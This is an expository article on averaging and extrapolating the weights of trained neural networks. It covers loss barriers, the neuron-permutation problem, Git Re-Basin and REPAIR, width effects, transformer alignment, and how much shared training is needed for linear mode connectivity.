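# Averaging and extrapolating the weights of trained neural networks

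## What does it mean to average two networks, or to go beyond them?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A small image classifier has a few hundred thousand weights, and a large language model has billions. Two trained networks with the same architecture (the same layers, of the same sizes) have the same number of weights in the same places, so they can be combined by averaging each weight in one with the matching weight in the other. This produces a third network of the same size without any training of its own. One can also extrapolate, which means moving each weight from its value in one network to its value in the other and then further in the same direction. Some of the networks produced this way perform better than both of the originals.

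Averaging weights is older than deep learning. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, trace the practice of averaging parameters over an optimiser's successive steps to Ruppert in 1988 and to Polyak and Juditsky in 1992, who studied it for convex problems, where the function to minimise is shaped like a single bowl. For separately trained neural networks, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, cite a 1996 proposal by Utans. According to Wolfe's history in *Model Merging*, that method performed about as well as averaging the outputs of several simple networks, and saved the storage and computation needed to keep them all.

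### Weights, checkpoints and the stages of training

Training starts from random weights. At each of thousands or millions of steps, the training program feeds the network a small batch of examples, computes a loss (a number that measures how wrong the outputs are) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, "stochastic" because the batches arrive in random order. Two runs with the same settings and starting weights therefore still end at different weights. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved during training, and each checkpoint is a network that one can run, test or average.

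Large models are trained in several stages. Pretraining, which takes the most time and computation, starts from random weights and uses a very large general dataset. A language model is pretrained to predict the next piece of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained checkpoint on a smaller dataset for a particular task. *Model soups* (2022) notes that the best vision and language models were often made this way. Fine-tuning a model to reproduce example answers is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

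Preference training usually follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the language model then trains to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the preferred and rejected answers. Both methods normally penalise the language model for differing greatly from its version at the start of preference training, so its weights tend to change only a little.

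Reinforcement learning trains a model by reward. The model produces an answer, something scores it, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is one form. In another, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the answer by checking whether the final number in a mathematics problem is right or whether code passes its tests.

### The line through two networks

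Write θ0 for the full list of weights of one network and θ1 for the list of the other. Every point on the straight line through them has the form

θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ0 + α·θ1

where the path coefficient α says how far along the line the point lies. At α = 0 the formula returns the first network and at α = 1 the second. At α = 0.5 it gives the plain average, the midpoint. At α = 1.5 the point lies beyond the second network, by half the distance between the two, as one can see by regrouping the terms:

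(1 − 1.5)·θ0 + 1.5·θ1 = θ1 + 0.5·(θ1 − θ0)

A weight that equals 2 in the first network and 4 in the second becomes 3 at the midpoint (α = 0.5) and 5 at α = 1.5. The same α applies to every weight. Points with α between 0 and 1 are interpolations, and those with α below 0 or above 1 are extrapolations. Swapping the order of the two networks turns α into 1 − α, so α = 1.5 in one order is the same point as α = −0.5 in the other.

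The same interpolation formula can average many networks. Izmailov and colleagues keep a running average and update it with each new checkpoint. If the average already contains n checkpoints, adding the next one means interpolating from the average toward the new checkpoint with α = 1/(n + 1). A model soup, a network whose weights are the average of several separately fine-tuned models, can be built the same way.

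Papers define the coefficient differently, so a careless reader can get a result backwards. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) and *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) put the coefficient on the first network, so their 0.3 is α = 0.7. ExPO, an extrapolation method for language models from *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), is even easier to misread, because its coefficient measures only the distance past the second model. An ExPO coefficient of 0.3 is α = 1.3, and the paper's search range of 0.1 to 0.5 is α = 1.1 to 1.5.

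ExPO also offers a useful way to picture extrapolation. Zheng and colleagues suppose that a better model exists somewhere on the line, and that the existing model is an interpolation between its own starting checkpoint and that better one. Solving for the unknown endpoint gives the extrapolation formula. With α = 1.3, the existing model sits 1/1.3, or about 77%, of the way from its starting checkpoint to the hypothetical one. The formula gives the hypothetical model's location, but whether that model is better has to be tested.

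When θ1 was fine-tuned from the checkpoint θ0, the difference τ = θ1 − θ0 is called a task vector. The line is then θ0 + α·τ, where α scales the fine-tuning change. Setting α = 0.5 adds half of that change to the starting weights, α = 1 adds all of it, and α = 1.5 adds one and a half times as much.

### Averaging weights against averaging predictions

The older and safer way to combine models is an output ensemble, which runs each model on the input and averages their predictions. But as Izmailov and colleagues point out, an ensemble of k models needs k times the computation of one model for every input. A network with averaged weights needs only as much computation as either of the networks it was made from.

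*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) defines two ways to combine a pair of image classifiers. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. One can mix the two networks' logits in the proportions 1 − α and α, which requires running both networks, or mix their weights in the same proportions and run the resulting network once. The two methods give identical answers for a model with a single layer, whose output is directly proportional to its weights, but not for deep networks, which multiply by one layer of weights after another. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) notes that networks are highly nonlinear functions of their weights, so there is no guarantee in advance that averaging two networks' weights will produce a sensible model.

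A toy network with two weights shows how badly averaging or extrapolating can go. The network multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second. Network A has weights 1 and 4, and network B has weights 4 and 1, so both networks and their output ensemble multiply the input by 4. The averaged network has weights 2.5 and 2.5, so it multiplies the input by 6.25. Extrapolating to α = 1.5 gives weights 5.5 and −0.5, so the network multiplies the input by −2.75, which has the wrong sign.

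If B is instead a network close to A, with weights 1.2 and 4.2, it multiplies its input by 5.04. The midpoint of the weights multiplies by 4.51, and the average of the two outputs is 4.52. Extrapolating the weights to α = 1.5 gives 5.59, and extrapolating the outputs in the same proportions gives 5.56. When two networks have similar weights, averaging or extrapolating the weights gives nearly the same result as doing so with the outputs. The problem with the first pair arose because the two networks did the same job with their parts arranged differently. Networks trained from different random starts usually differ in this way, which is why neuron matching reorders one network's hidden units before averaging.

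### The loss barrier

To find out whether two real networks combine well, one evaluates the loss at a series of points between them and looks for a hump. The loss barrier is the height of that hump:

B(θ0, θ1) = max over α in [0, 1] of { L(θ(α)) − [(1 − α)·L(θ0) + α·L(θ1)] }

Here L is the loss, and the part in square brackets is the mix of the two networks' own losses at the same α. Ito and colleagues measure the barrier this way, as does *REPAIR* (2022), which deals with independently trained networks. Both credit the definition to Entezari and colleagues. Two networks are linearly mode connected when the barrier between them is close to zero ("mode" here means a low point of the loss surface). Researchers have to choose what counts as close. Frankle and colleagues, who used classification error instead of loss, tested 30 evenly spaced points on each line and treated a rise of less than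 2 percentage points as zero.

The height of a barrier depends on the reference level. Suppose two networks have losses of 0.2 and 0.4, and the loss along the path between them peaks at 0.5 at the midpoint. Linear interpolation between the two losses gives 0.3 there, so the barrier measured from that level is 0.2. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) measures from the worse network's loss, which would give 0.1. Frankle and colleagues subtract the mean of the two errors wherever the peak falls. That is harmless for their pairs, which were trained with the same recipe and were about equally good. But if the loss rose in a straight line from 0.2 to 0.4, their method would give a barrier of 0.1 even though there is no hump. Such unequal losses are normal when one model is a further-trained version of the other.

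A classifier's loss can also change while its accuracy stays the same, because multiplying all of its logits by the same positive constant changes its confidence but not its predictions. Ito and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the logits before they compute the barrier.

Linear mode connectivity, meaning a barrier near zero, shows that the networks between the two work, but not whether any of them is an improvement. The formula gives exactly zero at α = 0, so the maximum can't be negative, even if the loss dips between the two networks. The barrier covers only α from 0 to 1, so it doesn't show what happens beyond either network.

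### How two models can be related

The result of averaging or extrapolating depends a lot on how much training history the two networks share. Two networks trained from different random starts, such as Kiss and colleagues' classifiers, have no checkpoint in common, even if they share an architecture, a dataset and a training recipe.

Siblings are two models trained separately from the same starting checkpoint. Frankle and colleagues make them by training a network for k steps, copying it, and training both copies to the end on differently ordered data. The copies share only their random starting weights when k = 0, and almost all of their training when k is near the end. Two language models fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint are also siblings, and they share all of pretraining.

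A child is a model trained further from a checkpoint, which is its parent. For example, a preference-trained model is the child of the SFT model it started from. Two checkpoints of a single run are, strictly, a parent and child too, but the data and objective stay the same between them, whereas a new stage of training usually changes both.

One reason to expect these histories to matter is that they affect how far apart the two networks' weights are. Song and Zheng use standard optimisation theory to bound the loss at the midpoint, which exceeds the mean of the two losses by at most (C/8)·‖θ1 − θ0‖², where ‖θ1 − θ0‖ is the distance between the two weight lists and C is a limit on how sharply the loss surface curves. Halving the distance cuts this bound to a quarter. Fine-tuning moves weights relatively little, so the bound is much lower for networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint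 than for unrelated networks. It is only an upper limit, though, and for networks far apart it can be too high to be informative.

The effect of extrapolation also depends on how the two networks are related. Extrapolating from a parent past its child to α = 1.5 adds another half of the total change that training made. This differs from training for longer, because training follows a winding path, while extrapolation continues the straight line from its start to its end. For siblings fine-tuned from a common checkpoint θs, with task vectors τ0 and τ1, the point at α = 1.5 is θs + 1.5·τ1 − 0.5·τ0. This exaggerates model 1's fine-tuning and subtracts half of model 0's, which makes sense only if model 1 learned something that model 0 got wrong or lacked.

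### What counts as better

Claims that a merged model "improves performance" can mean different things. Suppose two models score 60% and 70% on a test. The weakest standard for their average is the mean of the two scores, 65%. An averaged model that scores 67% beats that mean, but the 70% model is still the better choice for anyone who can run it. A stricter standard is the score of the better model, which an averaged model at 72% would beat. Many interpolated models do not meet this standard. Zheng and colleagues observe that interpolating between an SFT model and the preference-trained model derived from it usually gives a result between the two.

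Kiss and colleagues count a gain whenever a merged network beats whichever source model is nearer on the line. Near the 70% model, this means beating the better model. Near the 60% model, the bar is lower even than the mix. A tenth of the way along the line from the 60% model, the mix is 61%, but a merged network with 60.5% would count as a gain. This rarely matters for their own pairs, which are trained identically and are close in quality. An extrapolated network should be compared with the better model. The mix is not a useful bar there, because at α = 1.5 it would be −0.5 × 60 + 1.5 × 70 = 75%, which is a straight-line forecast rather than the score of an existing model.

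The hardest test for weight arithmetic is whether it beats further training with the same data and computing time. Weight arithmetic needs no training, but choosing α takes data and many test runs, and the unmerged model could have used those resources for more training. Zheng and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, ExPO. They chose its coefficient with the help of about 1,000 held-out prompts that the comparison models had not used, so they also trained those models further on the same 1,000 examples. The models still fell well short of ExPO. This comparison matches the data fairly but the computing time poorly, since the original preference training had used about 61,000 examples. A second full round on fresh data would have been a much stronger baseline.

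## Why does averaging networks from different random starts fail, and can reordering their neurons repair it?

Two classifiers trained from different random starts usually reach about the same accuracy, yet a network with the average of their weights often does little better than guessing. Most of this failure comes from the order of the hidden units. A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function and passes on the result. The function is usually relu, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The next layer adds up the units' results, and the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. Reordering the units, with each unit keeping its incoming and outgoing weights, therefore changes the order of the weights in the list but not the network's output.

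The smallest example has one input x and two hidden units. Network A computes

relu(x) + relu(−x) = |x|

Network A computes |x| with two hidden units. Its hidden weights, which multiply x on the way into the units, are 1 and −1, and its output weights are both 1. Network B is the same network with its hidden units swapped, so its hidden weights are −1 and 1, and it also computes |x|. The average of the two has hidden weights 0 and 0, so it outputs 0 for every x. At path coefficient α, the hidden weights are 1 − 2α and −(1 − 2α), so the network computes |1 − 2α|·|x|. This is correct only at α = 0 and α = 1, the two original networks. It is half the right answer at α = 0.25 and twice the right answer at α = 1.5. If B's units are first swapped back, the two networks have identical weights and every point on the line computes |x|.

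### Many weight lists for one function

The same trick works in any hidden layer of a deep network, provided that the weights into the next layer are reordered to match. If W is the matrix of weights into a layer and V the matrix of weights out of it, we replace W by PW and V by VPᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix. This reorders the rows of W and the columns of V in the same way. A layer of 512 units has 512 factorial possible orders. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10^3498 equivalent versions of a network with three such layers, and 10^55109 for ResNet50, a common image classifier with 50 layers. Chance determines which version a training run reaches, so two independent runs will practically never reach the same one.

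Starting two networks from the same random weights is not enough to make averaging work. In *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024) trained two copies of a small classifier, ResNet-20, from identical starting weights on differently ordered data. A wide ridge of high error separated the copies throughout training. Networks that also share some early training can behave differently.

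Networks that compute the same function can differ in the scale of their weights as well as the order of their neurons. Since relu(c·z) = c·relu(z) for any positive c, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the output unchanged. The two-weight networks of the previous section, with weights 1 and 4 in one and 4 and 1 in the other, differed in this way, with c = 4.

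Rescaling can do unlimited damage to an average. Take a unit with weight 1 going in and weight 1 coming out, and a copy of it with weights c and 1/c. Both multiply a positive input by 1. Their midpoint multiplies it by

(1 + c)/2 × (1 + 1/c)/2 = (2 + c + 1/c)/4

which is about 25.5 when c = 100 and grows without limit as c does. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, proved a general version. For a deep network with a relu-like function between its last two layers, and for any height one cares to name, there are two networks with zero loss and a barrier between them higher than that. Under a mild extra assumption this remains true even after the best possible reordering of the units between those two layers, although the proof leaves open whether reordering other layers as well would help.

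The construction needs very large weights, and Zhao and colleagues also show that the barrier between rescaled copies stays bounded if the weights do. Ordinary training rarely produces such extreme pairs of networks. Most training recipes include weight decay, which penalizes the squares of the weights. For a fixed product of ingoing and outgoing weight, this penalty is smallest when the two are the same size, so it pulls separately trained networks toward similar scales. Most attempts to repair averaging have focused on reordering neurons, because nothing in training gives separate networks the same neuron order.

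### Curved paths

Two networks can lie in the same valley even when the straight line between them crosses a high barrier. In the rescaling example, increasing c gradually from 1 to 100 moves the weights along a curve on which the output never changes. But the straight line between the curve's endpoints passes through networks whose outputs are wrong by a factor of up to 25.

In 2018, Draxler and colleagues (*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*) and Garipov and colleagues (*Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*) found that something similar holds for real networks. Both groups joined separately trained networks by curves along which training and test loss hardly changed. Garipov and colleagues held the two ends fixed and adjusted the curve between them to minimise the expected loss along it. They named the phenomenon mode connectivity, which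 is called "linear" when the path is straight. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (*Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, 2021) went from curves to multi-dimensional regions of low loss that connect many independently trained networks.

Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves that in a restricted model with one hidden layer of m units and n ≥ 2 inputs, some path connects two nearly optimal networks with a loss barrier of at most order m^(−1/(n+1)). This bound shrinks so slowly that, with three inputs, halving it takes 16 times as many units, and each additional input doubles that factor.

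Curved paths changed how researchers pictured the loss surface, but they are little help for averaging, because finding a curve takes further training and the average of two networks' weights lies on the straight line between them, not on the curve.

### The permutation conjecture

In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the order of hidden units accounts for nearly all of the barrier. They proposed that if sufficiently wide networks (networks with many units in each layer) are trained by SGD on the same task, one can with high probability reorder the hidden units of any of them so that the barrier to the others is close to zero. The loss surface would then look like a huge number of copies of one valley.

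Their evidence came mostly from small networks. According to *REPAIR*, they searched for good orderings with simulated annealing, a form of random search, and brought the barrier to nearly zero between very wide fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The barrier shrank with width but rose sharply with depth, and it was already large for simple networks of more than a few layers. They also proved a version of their claim for two-layer networks with random, untrained weights. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023), by Ferbach and colleagues, later extended the theory to wide two-layer networks trained with SGD.

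The conjecture is hard to refute by experiment, because a failed search for an ordering that removes the barrier may have missed one, and nobody can try all 10^55109 orderings. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed by hand networks with low loss that no reordering can connect. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, which covers only networks that SGD finds. But it shows that if the conjecture is true, the architecture alone can't explain it, and something about SGD must favor networks that reordering can connect.

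### Git Re-Basin

Ainsworth and colleagues gave the first fast way of finding good orderings for deep networks. Their main method, weight matching, looks for the ordering of network B that brings its weights as close as possible to those of network A. It works like this:

1. Start with B's units in their existing order.
2. Pick a hidden layer. Score every pairing of a unit in A with a unit in B by multiplying each weight into the one with the corresponding weight into the other, doing the same for the outgoing weights, and adding everything up. Which weights correspond depends on the current order of B's neighbouring layers.
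3. Find the one-to-one pairing of the units with the highest total score. This is a linear assignment problem, like giving each of 512 workers one of 512 jobs, and standard algorithms solve it exactly and quickly.
4. Reorder B's layer accordingly and move on to another layer. Keep going through the layers, in random order, until a full pass changes nothing.

In the |x| example, pairing A's first unit with B's first unit scores 1 × −1 = −1 for the ingoing weights and 1 for the outgoing weights, for a total of 0. Pairing it with B's second unit scores 1 + 1 = 2. Similarly, A's second unit scores 0 with B's second unit and 2 with B's first. The existing order therefore scores 0 in total and the swapped order scores 4, so the method swaps the units, which makes the two networks identical.

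Reordering never changes the length of B's weight list, and the squared distance between the two lists is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice the total score, so a higher score means a smaller distance. Each step can raise the total score but never lower it, and there are finitely many orderings, so the procedure ends. It may not end at the best answer, because reordering one layer changes the scores in its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best orderings for all layers together is NP-hard for networks of more than two layers, meaning no known fast method always solves it.

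The same paper also tested two other methods. Activation matching runs both networks on the same data and pairs units that respond alike. The third method learns the ordering by gradient descent to minimize the merged network's loss. It gave the lowest loss barriers but took by far the most computation. Weight matching came close to it in seconds to minutes without using any data.

On MNIST, all three methods brought the barrier to zero. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, they cut it by 67%. On CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten categories, the barrier remained after matching at standard width but fell to zero as the networks grew wider. This was the first time two independently trained ResNets had been connected by a straight line without a barrier.

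The widths were extreme. Ito and colleagues put the requirement at 32 times the standard width for ResNet-20 and 4 times for VGG-16, another image classifier. Since the number of weights between two layers grows with the product of their widths, a ResNet-20 at 32 times the width has about a thousand times as many weights. Ainsworth and colleagues also had to replace the networks' usual batch normalisation with layer normalisation. (Both rescale the signals inside a network. Batch normalisation relies on averages recorded during training, and layer normalisation calculates its scale afresh for each input.)

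Ainsworth and colleagues could not remove the barrier between networks early in training and took connectivity to emerge gradually. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) suggest that a good ordering exists much sooner. They matched the neurons of two fully trained VGG-16 networks and applied the resulting ordering to checkpoints saved throughout both runs. At every stage it reduced the error barrier to between 3 and 8 percentage points, compared with about 70 for unmatched networks at the end of training. Weight matching applied directly to the checkpoints failed until about epoch 80 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The method relies on large weights, which develop late, so the early failures were at least partly due to the search method missing a good ordering that existed.

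### Why the averaged signal shrinks

Even with good matching, accuracy dropped between deep networks of standard design. A 2020 method by Singh and Jaggi could match a unit in one network to a weighted mix of units in the other, which is more flexible than reordering. After this matching, the worst point between two ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 had 77% accuracy, while the networks themselves had more than 93%.

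Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues traced much of this loss to a statistical effect in *REPAIR*. Consider a unit in the first layer of the averaged network. Its weighted sum is exactly the average of the sums in the two matched units it came from, because both units see the same input. Write ρ for the correlation between those two sums over many inputs, which is 1 if they rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. If the two sums have equal variance, the variance of their average is

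Var(average) = (0.5 + 0.5·ρ) × Var(original)

Matched units in real networks have a correlation of only about 0.4, so the averaged unit keeps 70% of the variance. If every layer lost that much, under 3% would remain after ten layers. The formula is exact only for the first layer, but measurements show the same trend. In a matched and averaged 35-layer network on MNIST, the variance fell to almost nothing by the last layer, and in VGG and ResNet50 networks it fell more than tenfold. The late layers then give nearly the same response to every input, so they can't separate one class from another. The |x| example is the extreme case, because before the swap the two units' sums are x and −x, so ρ = −1 and the averaged unit has no variance.

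To restore the signal's strength, one runs the two source networks on training data and records the mean and standard deviation of each unit's sum. One then rescales and shifts each unit's sum in the merged network so that its mean and standard deviation equal the two sources' values mixed in the proportions 1 − α and α. This requires data, unlike weight matching, but no gradient descent.

After matching alone, the barrier between two ResNet50 networks on ImageNet was 76%. A standard ResNet50 classifies about 76% of the images correctly, so hardly any accuracy remained. The rescaling reduced the barrier to 20%. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 it removed 90% of the barrier and left 1.5%. Across all the architectures and datasets in the study, the reductions ranged from 60% to 100%. The method also works with batch normalisation and without any normalisation, so it removed the need for layer normalisation.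 But a merged ResNet50 that is 20 points worse than its sources is of no practical use, and the missing variance was evidently only part of the problem. A correlation of 0.4 means that the matched units respond somewhat differently to the same inputs, and rescaling doesn't change that.

### Width without reordering

Ito and colleagues averaged wide networks without reordering their neurons and lost only a few points of accuracy. Width may therefore help for reasons other than the usual explanation, which is that a wider network has more possible orderings, so a good one is more likely to exist. On CIFAR-10, the midpoint of two ResNet-20 networks at 32 times standard width lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy without reordering and 5.1 with weight matching, which reorders the neurons. For VGG-11 at 16 times standard width, the losses were 1.3 points without matching and 7.0 with it. On MNIST,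 matching reduced the loss from 0.5 points to nothing. These are averages over three merges each, with standard deviations of one to four points on CIFAR-10, so they don't establish that matching does harm. Randomly shuffling the neurons before averaging also made little difference.

Ito and colleagues explain this by the low rank of the weight matrices, which means that each layer responds to only a few directions among all the possible patterns of activity in the layer before. In a very wide layer, the few directions that matter to one network barely overlap with the few that matter to the other. The averaged weights can then carry both networks side by side with little interference. If the separation is perfect, the output of layer ℓ at path coefficient α is

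f_ℓ(θ(α)) = (1 − α)^ℓ · f_ℓ(θ0) + α^ℓ · f_ℓ(θ1)

At the midpoint, averaging halves each network's signal at every layer, so the logits of a merged network with L layers are the sum of the two networks' logits divided by 2^L. The merged network predicts the same labels as an output ensemble but with far too little confidence, so Ito and colleagues had to multiply its logits by a constant to bring the loss barrier close to zero.

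The formula also implies that a small move away from the midpoint upsets the even balance. In a ten-layer network at α = 0.4, the first network's logits outweigh the second's by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1. Under these conditions, most points on the line behave like one network or the other, and only a narrow stretch around the midpoint acts as an ensemble of both.

Low rank comes from training, and weight decay encourages it. When Ito and colleagues weakened the weight decay, the separation and the connectivity disappeared. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and similarly simple datasets because they could make the networks wide enough only for tasks like these. A network of ordinary width trained on a hard task uses more of its capacity, so the effect probably will not carry over.

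### More than two networks, and transformers

Averaging three or more networks requires a stronger condition than averaging two. Sharma and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the conjecture, in which each pair of networks has some ordering that connects it, from a strong form, in which one ordering per network connects all of them to each other. They argue that existing experiments supported only the weak form. To test the strong form, they trained three networks, reordered the first two to match the third, and measured the barrier between the first two. The barrier fell as the networks got wider but stayed much higher than when they matched the two directly.

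Csiszárik, Kiss and colleagues (2023), in *Mode Combinability*, ran the same kind of test and got a more favourable result. They matched two ResNet-20 networks to a third and found high accuracy all along the line between the two. In one example at 40 times standard width, even the worst mix of the three networks classified more than 91% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Width probably explains much of the difference, since Csiszárik and colleagues normally used networks 32 times the standard width. Sharma and colleagues conjecture that the strong form holds for wide enough networks.

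In *Mode Combinability*, Csiszárik and colleagues also combined such wide networks by giving each individual weight its own random coefficient between 0 and 1, and the accuracy barrier was only 1.2 points. In another experiment, they matched the units and then deliberately mismatched some of them, one layer at a time. In most layers, up to half of the units could be mismatched without much harm, and in some layers all of them could. But the network failed when they always took whichever of the two weights was closer to zero. These experiments suggest that a large region of working networks lies between two very wide networks, and that the exact pairing of units matters less than the success of matching algorithms might imply.

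Transformers, the architecture behind language models, needed more than reordering. One can reorder the hidden units in their feed-forward layers in the usual way, but other parts of the network allow a wider range of changes that leave the output the same. Attention heads determine which other words the model draws on when it processes a given word. A head uses its query and key weights only through their product, so one can multiply one of the matrices by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse. One can also rotate the residual stream, a shared list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, by any angle if one rotates the weights of every layer with it. Reordering covers only the rotations that swap axes, and it often left high barriers.

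Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used all of these freedoms. They reordered the feed-forward units, paired the attention heads by comparing their weight products, and calculated the single rotation that best aligns the two residual streams. They could then refine the alignment by training it on the task loss. This gave the first straight paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained vision transformers (image classifiers) and between independently trained copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the result does not show that averaging improves the networks. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes a general pattern in which a straight path between the raw weights typically fails but often works after accounting for such symmetries.

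### Can the mix beat its sources?

Merging two working networks is hardly worthwhile unless the result improves on them. Ainsworth and colleagues found a clear improvement on MNIST, where, after matching the networks' neurons, some weighted averages of the two had a lower test loss than either network. They also split CIFAR-100 between two networks. One trained on 20% of the examples from the first fifty categories and 80% of those from the other fifty, and the second trained on the rest. The merged network had a lower test loss than either source, but not a higher accuracy. Combining the two networks' outputs in an ensemble worked better, as did training a single network on all the data.

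The most careful measurements of such gains come from Kiss and colleagues. They trained 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of three widths, formed 50 pairs and applied Git Re-Basin's weight matching. They found an improvement near the endpoints rather than at the midpoint. A network that takes about 90% of each weight from one source and 10% from the other was slightly more accurate than the nearer source, an effect they named the BUMP. For each width they used training data to fix one small α, the second network's share of each weight (α = 0.1 at 16 times standard width), and they also counted the mirror-image point at 1 − α. The table gives the average change in test accuracy against the nearer source, in percentage points, with standard deviations in brackets.

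| Width | Toward a matched network | Toward an unmatched network | In a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | +0.05 (0.10) | −0.04 (0.11) | −0.01 (0.07) |
| 8 times | +0.12 (0.11) | −0.04 (0.12) | −0.01 (0.06) |
| 16 times | +0.18 (0.14) | −0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.05) |

Kiss and colleagues tested whether any small disturbance of the weights would help. Moving each network the same distance toward a random point as far away as its partner gave no gain. They also reflected about half of the partner's weights around the first network's, which left the partner just as far away on every weight but no longer a trained network. Moving toward this reflected point lowered accuracy slightly. Accuracy improved only when they moved a network toward another trained and matched network.

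The gain of 0.18 points is small, equal to 18 of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. The average over 100 measurements is clearly above zero, but the standard deviation implies that roughly one mix in ten is worse than its nearer source. The gain was negligible at standard width and twice that width, and it was smaller at 32 times standard width than at 16 times.

An ordinary ensemble, which averages the source networks' outputs, does much better than the mixed network. At 16 times standard width, the source networks averaged just under 95.0% accuracy and the mixed network reached 95.2%. Averaging the two source networks' logits gave 95.8%, about four times the gain for twice the computation. Kiss and colleagues also averaged the logits of a mixed network with those of the second source network. This reached 95.85%, barely above the ordinary ensemble, with the same amount of computation.

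Weaker networks gained more from mixing. After 60 of the 250 training epochs, the source networks had 90.0% accuracy and the mixed network had 91.3%. The largest gains came from networks that Kiss and colleagues had damaged by deleting the 95% of weights closest to zero, which lowered accuracy from about 94.5% to 74.6%. Mixing these networks raised accuracy by 1.5 to 1.6 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. This shows the effect is robust, but the mixed network is still more than 18 points worse than the undamaged originals. It may also have an advantage over its damaged sources, because their surviving weights need not be in the same places, so the mix can have up to twice as many nonzero weights as either source.

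The partner's contribution to the mixed network's improvement is hardly specific to that partner. At 16 times standard width, Kiss and colleagues found about 60 images per pair that the mixed network classified correctly and its nearer source did not, and about 40 where the reverse was true. The partner classified 41 of the 60 correctly, but an unrelated third network also classified 39 of them correctly. When the mixed network disagreed with its nearer source, it almost always switched to that source's second choice. Kiss and colleagues suggest that the partner sharpens decisions the network was already close to making, but they leave the mechanism open.

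Csiszárik and colleagues had earlier found mixes of three matched networks that outperformed all three, at widths from 10 to 40 times the standard. The best mix was sometimes inside the triangle formed by the networks and often on one of its edges. They selected these mixes by test accuracy, which makes the best one's reported accuracy too optimistic.

### Past the endpoints

Csiszárik and colleagues also tested extrapolation, by extending the line between two matched ResNet-20 networks (32 times standard width) in both directions, from α = −1 to α = 2. Between −0.25 and 1.25, training loss and accuracy were practically the same as for the original networks. Test performance began to fall slowly as soon as α left the range from 0 to 1. Unmatched networks got worse much faster in both directions. So extrapolating a short distance past a matched network gives a network that still works but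 isn't better.

The drop in accuracy beyond the endpoints fits with the gain just inside them. If accuracy varies smoothly along the line and rises with a small step from the first network toward the second, it has to fall with a small step the other way. An idealised calculation gives a reason for that slope. Suppose that after matching, each weight is a value shared by both networks plus independent noise from the two random starts. The noise variance at a point on the line is then (1 − α)² + α² times that of a single network. This factor falls to 0.82 at α = 0.1 and 0.5 at the midpoint, but rises to 1.63 at α = 1.25, which is beyond the second network.

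By this calculation, the best network should be at the midpoint, where the noise is smallest, but Kiss and colleagues found it near α = 0.1. Matched units agree only partly, and mixing units that compute different things does the most damage in the middle. Extrapolation is less promising still. Two networks trained by the same recipe from different random starts are about equally good, so the direction from one to the other mostly reflects chance differences, and there is no reason to expect it to lead to a better network.

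## How much training must two networks share before they can be averaged?

Networks trained from different random starts need their neurons matched before their average works, and usually need extra width as well. Two networks that share the first part of their training need neither. The shared part must be only a few percent of the training run for small image classifiers, and up to a fifth for larger ones. Two language models built from the same pretrained checkpoint share far more training than that, but for some pairs the average still performs badly because of how the models were trained after they separated.

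### Copying a network partway through training

To measure how much shared training is enough, Frankle and colleagues trained a network for k steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end on images in different random orders and with different random alterations. They measured the error barrier between the finished copies and repeated the process with a larger k.

They did this for five image classifiers, with three random starts and three pairs of data orders each. At k = 0, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest, LeNet, where it rose by less than a percentage point. As k increased, the barrier shrank and then disappeared. The table shows when the barrier fell below their 2-point threshold on test images.

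| Network | Dataset | Shared training needed | Share of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | none | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 28 epochs | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 epochs | 20% |

The ImageNet figures somewhat understate how much shared training is needed. Measured on the training images, the barrier for ResNet-50 disappeared later than epoch 18, and the barrier for Inception-v3 remained at the latest copying point tested.

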